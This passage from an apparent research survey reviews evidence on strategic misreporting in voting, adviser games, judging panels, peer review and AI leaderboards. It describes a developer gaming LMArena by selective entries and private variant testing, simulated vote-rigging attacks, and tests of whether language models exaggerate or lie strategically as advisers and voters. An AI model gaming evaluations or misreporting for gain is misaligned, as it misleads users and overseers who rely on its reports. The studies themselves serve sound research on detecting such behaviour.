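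In half the sessions, all three members voted at the same time. Of the 72 informed members in these sessions, 17 voted honestly and only 10 cast a ballot that would have made A win against honest colleagues. The largest group, 34 people, lied in the opposite direction by putting B, their second choice, first. Most of them said they wanted to avoid a bad result.

Their caution was reasonable, because about a quarter of the uninformed members' ballots weren't honest. If those members acted independently, both were honest only about 56% of the time. In the other sessions, the informed member saw the two actual ballots before voting, which removed the risk of guessing wrong. These members took about half of their opportunities to get a better winner, compared with 14% in the sessions where the informed member had to guess.

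Kube and Puppe also tested whether fairness was keeping people from misreporting, by varying whether A or B paid all three members equally, and found no significant difference. In a follow-up with 96 new participants, nobody had any information about the others, and 81% of those in the informed member's position voted honestly, compared with 31% of the members who had been informed. Information therefore caused misreporting, but much of that misreporting was meant to protect an acceptable result.

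Lies meant to keep a disliked option from winning can still mislead an aggregator that treats agreement as evidence. If adviser 1 falsely ranked B first to block C, the assistant would see three advisers who seemed to think B was the best draft.

Kube and Puppe suggest that people manipulate at most half the time in practice, since real votes are usually more complicated and the voters less experienced. That seems plausible for people who vote occasionally. But each participant was the informed member only once and heard no results until the end, so nobody could improve with practice. Holliday and colleagues' networks, which trained on many elections, did learn to exploit Borda.

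People also seem to find Borda harder to play well than simpler rules. *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (Bassi, 2015) compared it with plurality and with approval voting, in which voters name every option they find acceptable. Plurality produced the most honest votes and the most votes that were best replies to what others did. Borda produced the fewest of both, so a good deal of the lying under Borda probably didn't help the voters who lied.

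### One biased adviser

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. A sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most by matching the true number, while the sender wanted a higher choice, by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 depending on the session. In the model's most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals the exact number at the smallest bias, reveals only which of two groups the number is in at the middle two biases, and reveals nothing at the largest.

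As the theory predicts, senders conveyed less information when their bias was larger, but at large biases they always conveyed more than it predicts. With a bias of 4, messages should carry no information, so the true number should average 5 whatever the sender says. But when senders said "5", the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44% of cases. Receivers also relied on the messages more than the theory predicts.

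Cai and Wang explain this by how many steps ahead each person thinks. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed what they heard. A sender who expects to be believed asks for their own ideal number, and a receiver who expects this subtracts the bias. People could keep reasoning this way, but most stop after a few steps, so the messages remain partly honest. About 75% of the participants fitted one of these types.

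Average earnings were still close to those in the most informative equilibrium, because gains in some pairings offset losses in others. Someone who looked only at average earnings would have concluded that people played as the theory predicts.

*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years of experimental evidence supports the prediction that a larger bias reduces communication, but gives little or no support to the predictions about exactly what people will say and do.

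People may be more honest than predicted because they dislike lying or because they haven't worked out how to lie profitably. The honesty is more likely to survive practice and higher stakes if they dislike lying. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds, but professional advisers get far more practice than that. In *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication in Taiwan, the same people played a version with five possible states and a simpler one with three. They overcommunicated in both, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game, which suggests that difficulty accounts for at least some of the extra honesty.

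An adviser trained only to maximise its reward would have no reason to keep either kind. When biases were small, Condorelli and Furlan's learning programs even conveyed less information than equilibrium allowed.

### Two advisers and two issues

Battaglini's construction for two biased advisers is easiest to apply when each adviser is neutral on one of the two issues, because the principal can then listen to each adviser only on that issue.

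*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011) tested a very small version of this with students in Taiwan. The state had two parts, left or right and up or down. One sender had a reason to be honest about the first part, and the other had a reason to be honest about the second. Over the last 30 of 50 rounds, receivers who heard both senders identified the whole state 73% of the time. Receivers who heard only one sender did so 45% of the time, close to the 50% they could expect from learning one part and guessing the other. By the last two rounds, the rate with two senders had risen to 85%.

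Receivers worked out which sender to trust on which part, even when the two senders contradicted each other. The published version, *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015), adds that receivers almost always followed the advice when each sender could comment only on the part where honesty was in its interest. This restriction also made senders more honest, especially in games where they had often lied when free to comment on everything. An aggregator that knows on which parts each adviser is neutral could impose the same restriction by asking each one only about those parts.

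Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, made the task much harder. They ran experiments with 249 students at New York University. The state was a point on each of two circles with 360 positions each, which gave 129,600 possibilities. Two experts saw the state and each recommended a pair of points, and a receiver then chose a pair. In the easiest condition, each expert was unbiased on one circle and wanted the receiver to go 60 degrees too far on the other.

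Just under a quarter of the receivers' decisions in the last five rounds of that condition matched the state exactly. Receivers scored 77% on a scale where 0% means learning nothing and 100% means always finding the state.

Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that neither expert was neutral on either circle. In theory the receiver could still learn everything, but the score fell to 56% after a partial rotation and 39% after a full one. Only one of the 665 decisions in the two rotated conditions was exactly right.

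The experts used much the same strategy in every condition. They exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, often by about as much as the bias itself. But their reports got noisier as the biases rotated, which explains up to half of the loss. Most of the rest came from receivers, who treated the two circles as unrelated problems.

An example shows what they missed. Suppose the truth is 100 on both issues. Expert 1 wants a lower figure on issue 1 and a higher one on issue 2, while expert 2 wants higher figures on both. Each expert's bias is the same size on both issues, and so is the expert's exaggeration.

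| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 100 |
| Expert 1, who exaggerates by 40 | 60 | 140 |
| Expert 2, who exaggerates by 80 | 180 | 180 |
| Typical receiver's choice | 120 | 95 |

On issue 2 both experts push upwards, so the gap of 40 between their figures is the difference between their exaggerations. On issue 1 they push in opposite directions, so the gap of 120 is the sum. The exaggerations must therefore be 40 and 80, and the receiver can subtract them to find the truth on both issues.

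Participants instead handled each issue separately, in a sensible way. Where the experts pushed in opposite directions, most receivers averaged the two figures, giving more weight to the less biased expert if there was one. Where both experts pushed the same way, most took the less extreme figure and subtracted a fixed amount, commonly about 45 in the fully rotated condition. In that condition, the best strategy that treated issues separately would have scored 59%, while combining information across the issues would have scored 72%.

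Vespa and Wilson tried two ways of helping receivers. They replaced the circles with a single square, so that receivers chose one point instead of two, and gave another group 15 rounds of practice as receivers after the main game instead of five. Neither change led people to combine the information. A program could easily do the arithmetic if it knew the direction of each adviser's bias, so this failure is more relevant to human principals than to automated aggregators. Where a person makes the final decision, it would help to divide the question into issues on which at least one adviser is neutral.

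### What people do with contradictory advice

In Ambrus and Takahashi's budget example, the policymaker discouraged lying by giving everything to healthcare if the analysts' reports added up to more than the budget.

Lai and colleagues tested whether people respond like this by removing one of the four states, the combination of right and down. If the first sender said "right" and the second said "down", at least one of them was lying. Honesty was an equilibrium only if the receiver then chose left and up, contradicting both messages, at least half the time. Receivers never did. They nearly always believed one of the senders, and were equally likely to believe either.

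That made lying profitable. When the state was left and down, the first sender earned 20 points by being honest and could expect about 25 by saying "right". In the last 30 rounds, receivers learned the state from honest messages 60% of the time, compared with 80% in a similar game with all four states. The 2015 version, which used different payoffs, also found less honesty with three states and the same reluctance to punish. A principal who decides case by case is unlikely to punish when doing so makes no sense in that case, but a published rule could commit an aggregator to punishing anyway.

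Of the 44 senders in the three-state game, 19 were honest more than 70% of the time in the state where lying would have earned them more points. Lai and colleagues could explain the results well by assuming that some people always tell the truth and the rest respond to incentives. Anyone combining rankings who relies on these truth-tellers can't expect the same proportion of them among advisers built to earn as much as possible.

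Contradictory advice was also the main problem in an experiment on competition between advisers. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), 192 students at the University of Trento played 30 rounds online. A computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One adviser always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other "negative". Both saw the number, and a false report cost them more the further it was from the truth. In half of the groups only the first adviser could report, and in the rest both could.

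| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 72% | 74% |
| Truthful reports | 57% | 49% |
| Points senders spent on lying, per round | 86 | 182 |

Adding a second sender did not significantly help decision-makers. They guessed correctly 95% of the time when the two reports agreed on the sign, but only 49% of the time when the reports disagreed, which is no better than chance. Each sender spent about as much on lying as a lone sender did, so the total roughly doubled and the senders ended up worse off.

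Decision-makers could in theory have guessed correctly every time, even with one sender. A sender gained 800 points by persuading them and lost 800 points by misreporting the number by 96. If they had believed the first sender only when it reported 96 or more, that sender could have profited from persuading them only when the number really was positive. But an honest sender would then have had to exaggerate to be believed, and senders hardly ever reported such high numbers.

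Other experiments on a single issue have given mixed results. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) found in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* that two biased committee members helped a legislature make better decisions. However, Albertazzi and colleagues report in their review that decisions in that experiment were no better with two experts than with one. Opposing advisers helped most reliably in experiments where each could be trusted on an issue. Simply adding an adviser with the opposite bias, as Krishna and Morgan's theory recommends, has worked less well with people.

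### Reviewers who compete with the people they review

In *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), the advisers had their own work among the options, unlike those in the studies above. Participants created pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of three exhibitions and reviewed one another's submissions. In some sessions, every accepted picture earned a fixed reward. In others, the pictures accepted by an exhibition shared a prize, so a reviewer whose own picture was accepted earned more if rival pictures were rejected.

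Sharing the prize made reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. It also led participants to make more varied pictures, so competition had some benefit. Exhibitions rejected more pictures under competition, but the accepted ones were no better on average, because reviewers also turned down more good work. Balietti and colleagues checked this against more than 23,000 ratings from people online who had no stake in the game.

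Since the experimenters decided which sessions were competitive, the difference is good evidence that competition caused the unfair reviews. In a real panel, it would be hard to tell whether a harsh reviewer was protecting their own work or just had high standards. The result also shows a limit of impartial rules, because a reviewer who shares a prize can gain from a rival's rejection even if the reviews don't affect whether the reviewer's own picture gets in.

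### Paying people to agree

Many peer prediction schemes have equilibria in which nobody reports anything useful. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people find those equilibria in *Trick or Treat*, an online experiment. Players repeatedly received private information about which of two kinds of sweet a house was giving out. They then reported it, and their payment depended on the other players' reports.

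Many groups learned to coordinate on uninformative reports, such as always naming the same sweet. Honesty didn't become the usual outcome even when the experimenters changed the payments to remove some of the uninformative equilibria or make them pay less. When pay didn't depend on the other players' reports, most people were consistently honest. The scheme therefore made reports worse when most people would have told the truth without it.

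The players had no stake in the result and didn't have to work to learn the answer, so the payments had little dishonesty or laziness to correct. Gao and colleagues also didn't test scores like those Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed, under which always giving the same answer earns nothing. But their players found the uninformative equilibria within a short online game, though they couldn't talk to one another. Advisers that work together for thousands of rounds would have far more chances to find them.

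## Evidence from panels and rankings in use

Football coaches, skating judges, astronomers and the companies on AI leaderboards have much more at stake than the students in laboratory experiments. Researchers assign preferences in the laboratory but not in these settings, so here they have to estimate what an honest report would have been, usually from the reports of colleagues who had nothing to gain.

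### The football coaches' poll

Until 2013, American college football had no playoff tournament. A formula combining polls and computer rankings helped decide which teams played in the Bowl Championship Series, the most lucrative end-of-season games. In one of the polls, about 60 head coaches each ranked their top 25 teams. A team earned 25 points for each first place, 24 for each second place, and so on down to 1. This is the Borda rule cut off after 25 places.

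Coaches could vote for their own teams. They could also gain when another team in their conference (league) did well, because the big games paid the teams' conferences, which shared the money among their universities.

In *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations*, Kotchen and Potoski (2014) studied ballots from 2005 to 2010 in which coaches ranked teams. Many coaches ranked the same teams, so the researchers could compare the ballots of coaches who stood to gain from a team's success with those of coaches who didn't. They also compared the ballots with computer rankings, which were free of these conflicts of interest. Coaches favoured their own teams, especially when more money was at stake. They also favoured other teams whose success would bring their own universities more money. A 2011 working-paper version put the average boost at more than two places for a coach's own team and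 nearly one place for teams from the same conference. An extra payoff of between $3.3 million and $5 million was associated with a boost of about one place.

Some of this could be sincere. A coach sees their own players every day and may honestly overrate them. Coaches also ranked teams they had beaten more favourably, which makes their own record look better, but they might simply have found those teams hard to beat. The link with money is harder to explain as honest opinion, since the size of a payment is not evidence of how well a team plays.

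One coach's favouritism rarely matters by itself. If one of 60 voters moves a team up two places, that adds two points to a total that can reach 1,500. Favouritism matters when two teams are almost tied, or when all the coaches in a conference share the same bias.

From 2005 the organisers published each coach's final regular-season ballot. That year Oregon's coach, whose team was about to lose a place in one of the big games to Notre Dame, ranked Oregon fourth and Notre Dame ninth. Kotchen and Potoski therefore measured favouritism on ballots that coaches knew the public would see. Publication didn't eliminate the favouritism, but there are no public ballots from before 2005 to show whether it helped.

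A playoff replaced the old system in 2014, and a selection committee now chooses the teams. Members must leave the room when the committee discusses a university that employs them. This stops them from voting for their own team, but they can still mark down its rivals.

### Favouritism and vote trading in figure skating

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a Russian skating pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. A French judge admitted to colluding with a Russian colleague, then retracted the admission. The scandal led to a completely new scoring system and a good deal of research on how skating judges behave.

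Measuring favouritism is fairly easy, because all the judges on a panel watch the same performance. If a judge gives a skater from their own country a higher score than the other judges do, and doesn't do the same for other skaters, the skater's quality can't explain the difference. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 publications. The 12 studies with the strongest statistical methods all found that judges favoured compatriots in at least some sports. The extra marks amounted to between 13% and 50% of the standard deviation of the judges' scores for a single performance, so the bias was smaller than the ordinary disagreement between judges.

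Vote trading is much harder to detect. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, summarises his research on how the rest of the panel behaved. Skaters with a compatriot on the panel also got higher scores from the other judges, and this accounted for most of their advantage. They even benefited when a compatriot was judging a different event, which fits with judges trading votes across events.

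In ski jumping, unlike in figure skating, Zitzewitz found that the other judges marked down a jumper who had a compatriot on the panel by just enough to cancel the compatriot's favouritism. He attributes much of the difference between the sports to who picks the judges. Ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased judges for the Olympics, and judges seemed to restrain themselves at lesser events to improve their chances of selection. In figure skating, the national federations picked the judges and sent the most biased ones.

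Both of these results are now in some doubt. Researchers have to measure how the rest of the panel reacts to a skater's compatriot by comparing performances with and without a compatriot judge, and the skaters in the two groups may not be equally good. At the Grand Prix Final, for example, federations with qualified skaters have priority in supplying judges. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, studied ten seasons of major competitions, with nearly 207,000 scores from 620 judges. After they controlled for a skater's past results, start position and choreographer, the evidence that judges favour their colleagues' compatriots became much weaker. They add that courtesy between colleagues could produce the same pattern as a deal. However, their data begin in 2016, so vote trading may have been common in Zitzewitz's period and declined since. In ski jumping, Braeunig cites later work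 in which the apparent correction by other judges shrank substantially after the researchers controlled for home advantage.

### Whether trimming and anonymity helped

After 2002, the International Skating Union (ISU) replaced the old marks with points for each element of a performance. It also enlarged the panels for a time, discarded the scores of three of the 12 judges at random, and stopped revealing which judge had given which score. Zitzewitz points out that averaging nine of the 12 scores, chosen at random, gives roughly the average of all 12 plus a random number. In one case, discarding scores at random changed who won a medal.

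The current system uses a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. Suppose nine judges give a skater 7, 7.25, 7.25, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 7.75, 7.75 and 8 for presentation, and one who honestly gave 7.5 considers exaggerating.

| Judge's mark | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 (honest) | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 7.75 | 7.53 | 7.54 |
| 9 | 7.67 | 7.57 |

Trimming removes more than half of the gain from an outrageous mark. But a small exaggeration that stays within the range of honest marks counts for a seventh of the result instead of a ninth. If all nine judges are equally likely to give the highest or lowest mark, each judge's mark has a 7/9 chance of counting, so its average weight is $7/9 \times 1/7 = 1/9$, the same as without trimming. On average, then, trimming gives no protection against a very small bias. Liu and Shen likewise calculate that it removes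 only a small part of a premium of typical size.

Heavy trimming might encourage collusion, because a judge whose exaggerated score will be thrown out has more reason to look for allies. Zitzewitz suggested in 2006 that trimming may have made vote trading easier in figure skating, but Braeunig notes that nobody has established the cause.

The ISU argued that anonymity would let judges break their deals in secret, much as the secret ballot protects voters from anyone who has bought their vote. This is reasonable, since coalitions are fragile when their members can't check on one another. But anonymity also prevents journalists, fans and researchers from checking on the judges.

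Zitzewitz found that biases grew by about 20% after the ISU changed the scoring and introduced anonymity. Since the scores no longer had judges' names attached, he could measure only the total benefit of having a compatriot on the panel, without separating favouritism from vote trading. But Braeunig reports that, relative to the usual disagreement between judges, the same benefit fell from 17.8% of a standard deviation under the old scoring to 13.7% under the new. Because the ISU made both changes together, neither figure isolates the effect of anonymity.

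The International Skating Union ended anonymous judging after the 2015/16 season. Braeunig reports that Fang and Ho (2024) found no reduction in bias from greater transparency in figure skating, although they didn't allow for some judges being more generous than others. In ski jumping, publishing the scores seems to have reduced bias. There's no good evidence that anonymity helped, and it made it harder to find out whether it did.

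### Separating strategy from taste

A Canadian judge might score a Canadian skater highly to help the skater win, or because Canadian coaches and judges share an idea of what good skating looks like. Comparing the judge's scores with the rest of the panel's can't distinguish between these explanations. Liu and Shen looked for situations in which a strategic judge would behave differently from a sincere one.

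In some competitions, the start order of the first segment is random. A judge's taste doesn't depend on when a compatriot skates, but strategy does. A judge whose compatriot skates early doesn't know how the others will perform, so can't tell how large a premium it will take to change the placings, while one whose compatriot skates last knows whether a premium would make any difference. Liu and Shen found that the premium fell as the competition went on. They treat the premium for the last skater as the most that taste and familiarity could explain, which leaves at least a fifth of the average premium for other causes.

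That estimate may not isolate dishonesty, because honest judges who have seen only a few performances might rely more on what they already know about a compatriot, which would also make the early premium larger.

The penalty for rivals is more convincing evidence of strategy. Judges gave lower marks to rivals who skated after the judge's compatriot, but only while the compatriot still had a chance of a good placing. In the second segment, where the leaders skate last, the penalty grew from about zero when the compatriot skated first to about half a percent of the marking scale when the compatriot skated last. It's hard to see why a judge's sincere dislike of a rival's style would disappear once the compatriot no longer had a chance of placing well.

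These effects are small but can decide close events. Akabas, in the sports business outlet Sportico, found that judges in the short programmes at the 2026 Winter Olympics gave skaters from their own country 1.93 points more on average than other judges did. Averaged over nine judges, that comes to about 0.2 points. Liu and Shen simulated the same Olympics with panels redrawn under the official rules. A different couple won the ice dance title in 45% to 57% of the redraws, and a different skater won the women's title in 20% to 27%, depending on how Liu and Shen modelled honest disagreement between judges.

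They recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel when possible. The ISU is also trying to reduce the room for judgement. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026) describes tests of a six-camera system that measures features such as the height and rotation of jumps. The system should help the technical panel, which identifies the elements and their errors. Such a system won't determine how many points a programme deserves for its composition, so judges will still have plenty of scope for favouritism.

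### Applicants who rank one another

Astronomers request far more telescope time than is available, and reading all the proposals exhausts the panels that rank them. In 2009, the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari suggested in *Telescope time without tears* that the applicants do the ranking instead. Each would rank a handful of other people's proposals, and the aggregator would combine the rankings with a version of the Borda rule.

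Applicants who rank each other's proposals gain by ranking strong rivals low. To discourage this, Merrifield and Saari proposed moving an applicant's own proposal up slightly if their ranking was close to the consensus, and down if it wasn't. An impartial rule would forbid this adjustment, because it lets applicants affect their own position.

It also penalizes unusual opinions, as peer prediction does. Suppose an applicant is ranking seven proposals and is the only one who knows that a new instrument has made the least promising-looking one feasible. The applicant thinks it should come first but expects the others to put it last. Ranking it first reverses six of the 21 pairs in the expected consensus, whereas copying the consensus reverses none.

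In 2013 the US National Science Foundation tried such a scheme on engineering grants, asking each applicant to review seven proposals. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) analysed its rules mathematically in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*. They concluded that the scheme favoured uncontroversial proposals and that even two colluding applicants could do serious damage, because the bonus was too weak to deter them. They did not examine how the applicants behaved.

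Observatories later adopted the idea without the bonus. ALMA, a large array of radio telescopes in Chile, now has applicants rank ten proposals each for most of its observing time. Without the bonus, applicants are no longer under pressure to conform, but they again have a reason to rank rivals' proposals too low. The main protection is the size of the pool. With 1,000 proposals, the chance that an applicant is assigned any particular rival's proposal is about 1%, and about nine other people also rank that proposal. In a pool of 15, an applicant would rank most of the competing proposals.

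In 2018, the European Southern Observatory ran a trial alongside its normal process in which applicants ranked proposals. Kerzendorf and colleagues (2020) reported that the applicants' rankings agreed with those of the ordinary panels about as well as panel members agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the quality of the results, but data like these could easily include a modest amount of strategic ranking. The clearest evidence that competition makes reviewers unfair still comes from laboratory experiments such as the art exhibition game.

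### Leaderboards for AI models

Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, ranks language models by its users' votes. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time against it. Most voters have no stake in the result, but the models' developers do, because a high position brings publicity and customers.

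A developer can improve its position without any dishonest votes by choosing what to enter. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking that it had tuned for conversation, and it took second place. When LMArena added the version that Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd. The voters were probably reporting their real preferences in both cases, but anyone who used the ranking to choose a model would have been misled. LMArena said that Meta hadn't followed its policy as expected, and changed its rules to make entries reproducible.

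Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before that release. If a developer publishes only its best result, some of that result is luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-rated one will score about 20 points above its true level on average. New votes after release would correct this error. But if some variants please voters more than others, the advantage from choosing the most pleasing one would remain. A developer that can test many variants can also learn what voters like, whether or not it makes answers more useful. LMArena disputed the study's conclusions and said that any developer could test models before release. It has since made a correction for length and formatting part of its standard ranking, so that models gain less from long, heavily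 formatted answers.

Dishonest voting is also possible. Two 2025 papers, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues) and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues), simulated it using past votes from Chatbot Arena. Both found that hiding the models' names gave less protection than it seemed to. A few hundred to a few thousand coordinated votes could move a model up several places, even though the site had collected well over a million. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators, who strengthened their defences against automated and suspicious voting. The studies measured what an attacker could achieve, and don't show that anyone has done it.

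### What field data cannot settle

Even a large and consistent bias may not be deliberate. Braeunig describes experiments in which gymnastics judges gave higher scores to performers they had seen before, even if they didn't remember them. Judges see their compatriots more often than other athletes, so some favouritism may come from familiarity alone. Of the 12 studies in Braeunig's review that looked for strategic behaviour, eight found signs of it, though many relied on differences that the researchers hadn't tested statistically. Scholten and colleagues (2020) found that ski jumping judges were no more biased on decisive jumps than on others, and concluded that the bias was probably unintentional.

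A careful manipulator can also look less biased than a sincere partisan. Suppose a judge adds two points for each compatriot who could win a medal and takes two points from each one who has no chance. If there are equal numbers of both, the judge's average bias is zero, and a federation that monitors averages will not detect it. The same check would flag a judge who adds one point for every compatriot out of loyalty. Some of the studies in Braeunig's review report signs that judges raise the scores of compatriots who could win a medal and lower the scores of those who have no chance.

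Researchers can find manipulation only where they can predict what it would look like, as Liu and Shen did with the start order. In the French judge's case in 2002, by contrast, statistical analyses of the scores found no direct evidence of misconduct. Without the judge's admission, the vote would have looked like an honest opinion from one of the nine judges.

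## Language models tested as advisers and voters

Experimenters can ask a language model to make the same judgment twice and change only the stakes, because they can start the model afresh each time. They can't do this with a skating judge, for example by having the judge score the same performance once with a compatriot in the contest and once without. The tests in this section used models as released, without further training on the task. None of the models was among the strongest available by December 2026, and some were about two years old.

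### Advice from a biased model

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models in the salesperson's position in Sobel and Crawford's game. The prompt gave each model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias and the payoff rule, and the model sent one message. Four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3.

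Over 39,569 calls, the models revealed far more information than any equilibrium of the game allows. The table reports information on a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages always show which twentieth of the range the state is in).

| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
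| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies. Cai and Wang's participants also revealed more than the theory predicts, but the models' messages followed a much simpler pattern. Most were just a number equal to the true state plus the bias. If the right discount was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, a typical message was "0.62". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this formula, although a third of the prompts stressed honesty. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference either.

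It is unclear whether to call this honest, because 0.62 could be either a false statement of the right discount or a candid request for the discount the salesperson would like. Either way, a manager who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the right discount. A manager who doesn't know the bias could estimate it from past advice, but only after learning what the right discounts were. A manager who has asked for "a good one" and never learns which draft was best can't distinguish a biased adviser's 0.62 from an unbiased adviser's.

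### Able to be vague, but not inclined to be

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could produce the vague messages that the theory predicts. In some prompts, they told the model that an equilibrium consists of intervals and gave the number of intervals at the given bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20–64%. The four older models almost never named one.

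The researchers nearly reported the opposite result for GPT-5.5. To estimate how much the messages revealed, their program took the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from those numbers to the true states. This worked for messages such as "0.62". But once the prompts mentioned intervals, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At the smallest bias, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium, yet the program scored the model as using only two intervals and conveying 0.17 units of information. Decoding each type of message separately raised the score to 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium level. The researchers also added a check that compares the interval in the text with the correct ones, without fitting a line. The percentages in the previous paragraph come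 from that check.

Naming the right interval doesn't prove that a model worked it out, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and was probably in the training data. The researchers therefore ran another version in which they overstated the number of intervals by two, so that no equilibrium with that many intervals existed. Despite the false number, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages. No other model did so more than 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 often answered with labels such as "Interval 9", as if the false number were correct, so it may only have been filling in a familiar formula.

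The reasoning models could therefore produce equilibrium messages when given a large hint, but never adopted them unprompted. The main reason is probably that vagueness didn't pay in this test. The receiver was a program that the researchers fitted to each model's own messages, so its choices were right on average. Let $a$ be its choice, $\theta$ the state and $b$ the bias. Because $a-\theta$ averages zero,

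$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\theta-b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(a-\theta)^2\big] + b^2.$$

The sender's average loss therefore equals the receiver's average loss plus a constant. With such a receiver, the sender can reduce its own loss only by helping the receiver be more accurate. Telling a model how many intervals to use raised the model's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

Adding the bias would have worked even better on a manager who believed every figure, since the salesperson would have received almost exactly the discount it wanted. Intervals matter when the manager and salesperson keep adjusting to each other, which a single message to a fitted program can't reproduce. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness is advantageous. Misunderstanding the game explains little of the reasoning models' behaviour,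 because they correctly identified both sides' ideal actions in 41 of 45 separate questions about it.

### Elections with a known profitable lie

A voting test can include elections in which a voter gains by misreporting its preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* describes 600 elections with five voters and three, four or five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a version of Copeland's rule. The prompt includes the other four ballots and the tie-break, so the model in effect votes last. A program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, and records which ones produce a winner that the model's assigned ranking places higher than the winner under honest voting. Half of the elections have at least one such ballot.

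Testing models both in elections where a lie can help and in elections where none can distinguishes strategy from confusion. A model that lies only where lying helps has understood the election, while one that lies just as often where it can't help is probably reordering its ballot simply because it was told to be strategic. The test also records whether a successful lie was the best one available. Different versions of the prompt ask for sincerity, stress civic duty, ask for the best winner, or address the model as an expert.

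The paper reports no results for language models, only for simple baselines. A ballot chosen at random succeeds in 22% of the elections where some lie works, so a model that succeeded 25% of the time would have shown very little skill. In the other elections, 93% of random ballots are false and gain nothing. The random success rate is lowest under Borda, at 13%, and highest under instant runoff, at 30%. But winning ballots can be rare and still easy to find, and Borda was easier than instant runoff to exploit for the small networks that Holliday and colleagues trained. Of the 24 ballots adviser 1 could have submitted under Borda, only ACDB and ADCB make A win outright, and four others produce a tie between A and B. An adviser can find both winning ballots immediately by putting the favourite first and its main rival last.

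### Rules that reward honesty and rules that don't

There is evidence that language models have misreported their preferences for gain in matching markets, where a rule assigns applicants to places based on the rankings they submit. Unlike an adviser, an applicant reports what it wants for itself, but both can choose between an honest ranking and one that serves them better.

Suppose applicants 1 and 2 both like school X best, and X prefers applicant 2. Applicant 1 likes Y second and Z last. Applicant 3 likes Y best, but Y prefers applicant 1. The Boston rule, which Boston's public schools once used, fills places permanently in each round. If everyone is honest, applicant 2 gets X and applicant 3 gets Y in the first round, which leaves applicant 1 with Z. Applicant 1 can get Y by falsely ranking it first, so the Boston rule isn't strategy-proof for applicants. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof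 for them. Under it, schools hold applicants only provisionally. After X rejects applicant 1, applicant 1 applies to Y and displaces applicant 3, getting Y without lying.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran markets with five applicants and five places, and told every applicant everyone's preferences. The applicants were copies of GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, or of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers compared their honesty with that of people in earlier experiments:

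| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest rankings, people | Honest rankings, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship (applicants choose in random order) | yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | about 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | no | about 70% | 87% |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance cover the two sets of preferences that the human experiment also used, and the instructions were the same. The comparison with the human results is looser for random serial dictatorship because the instructions differed.

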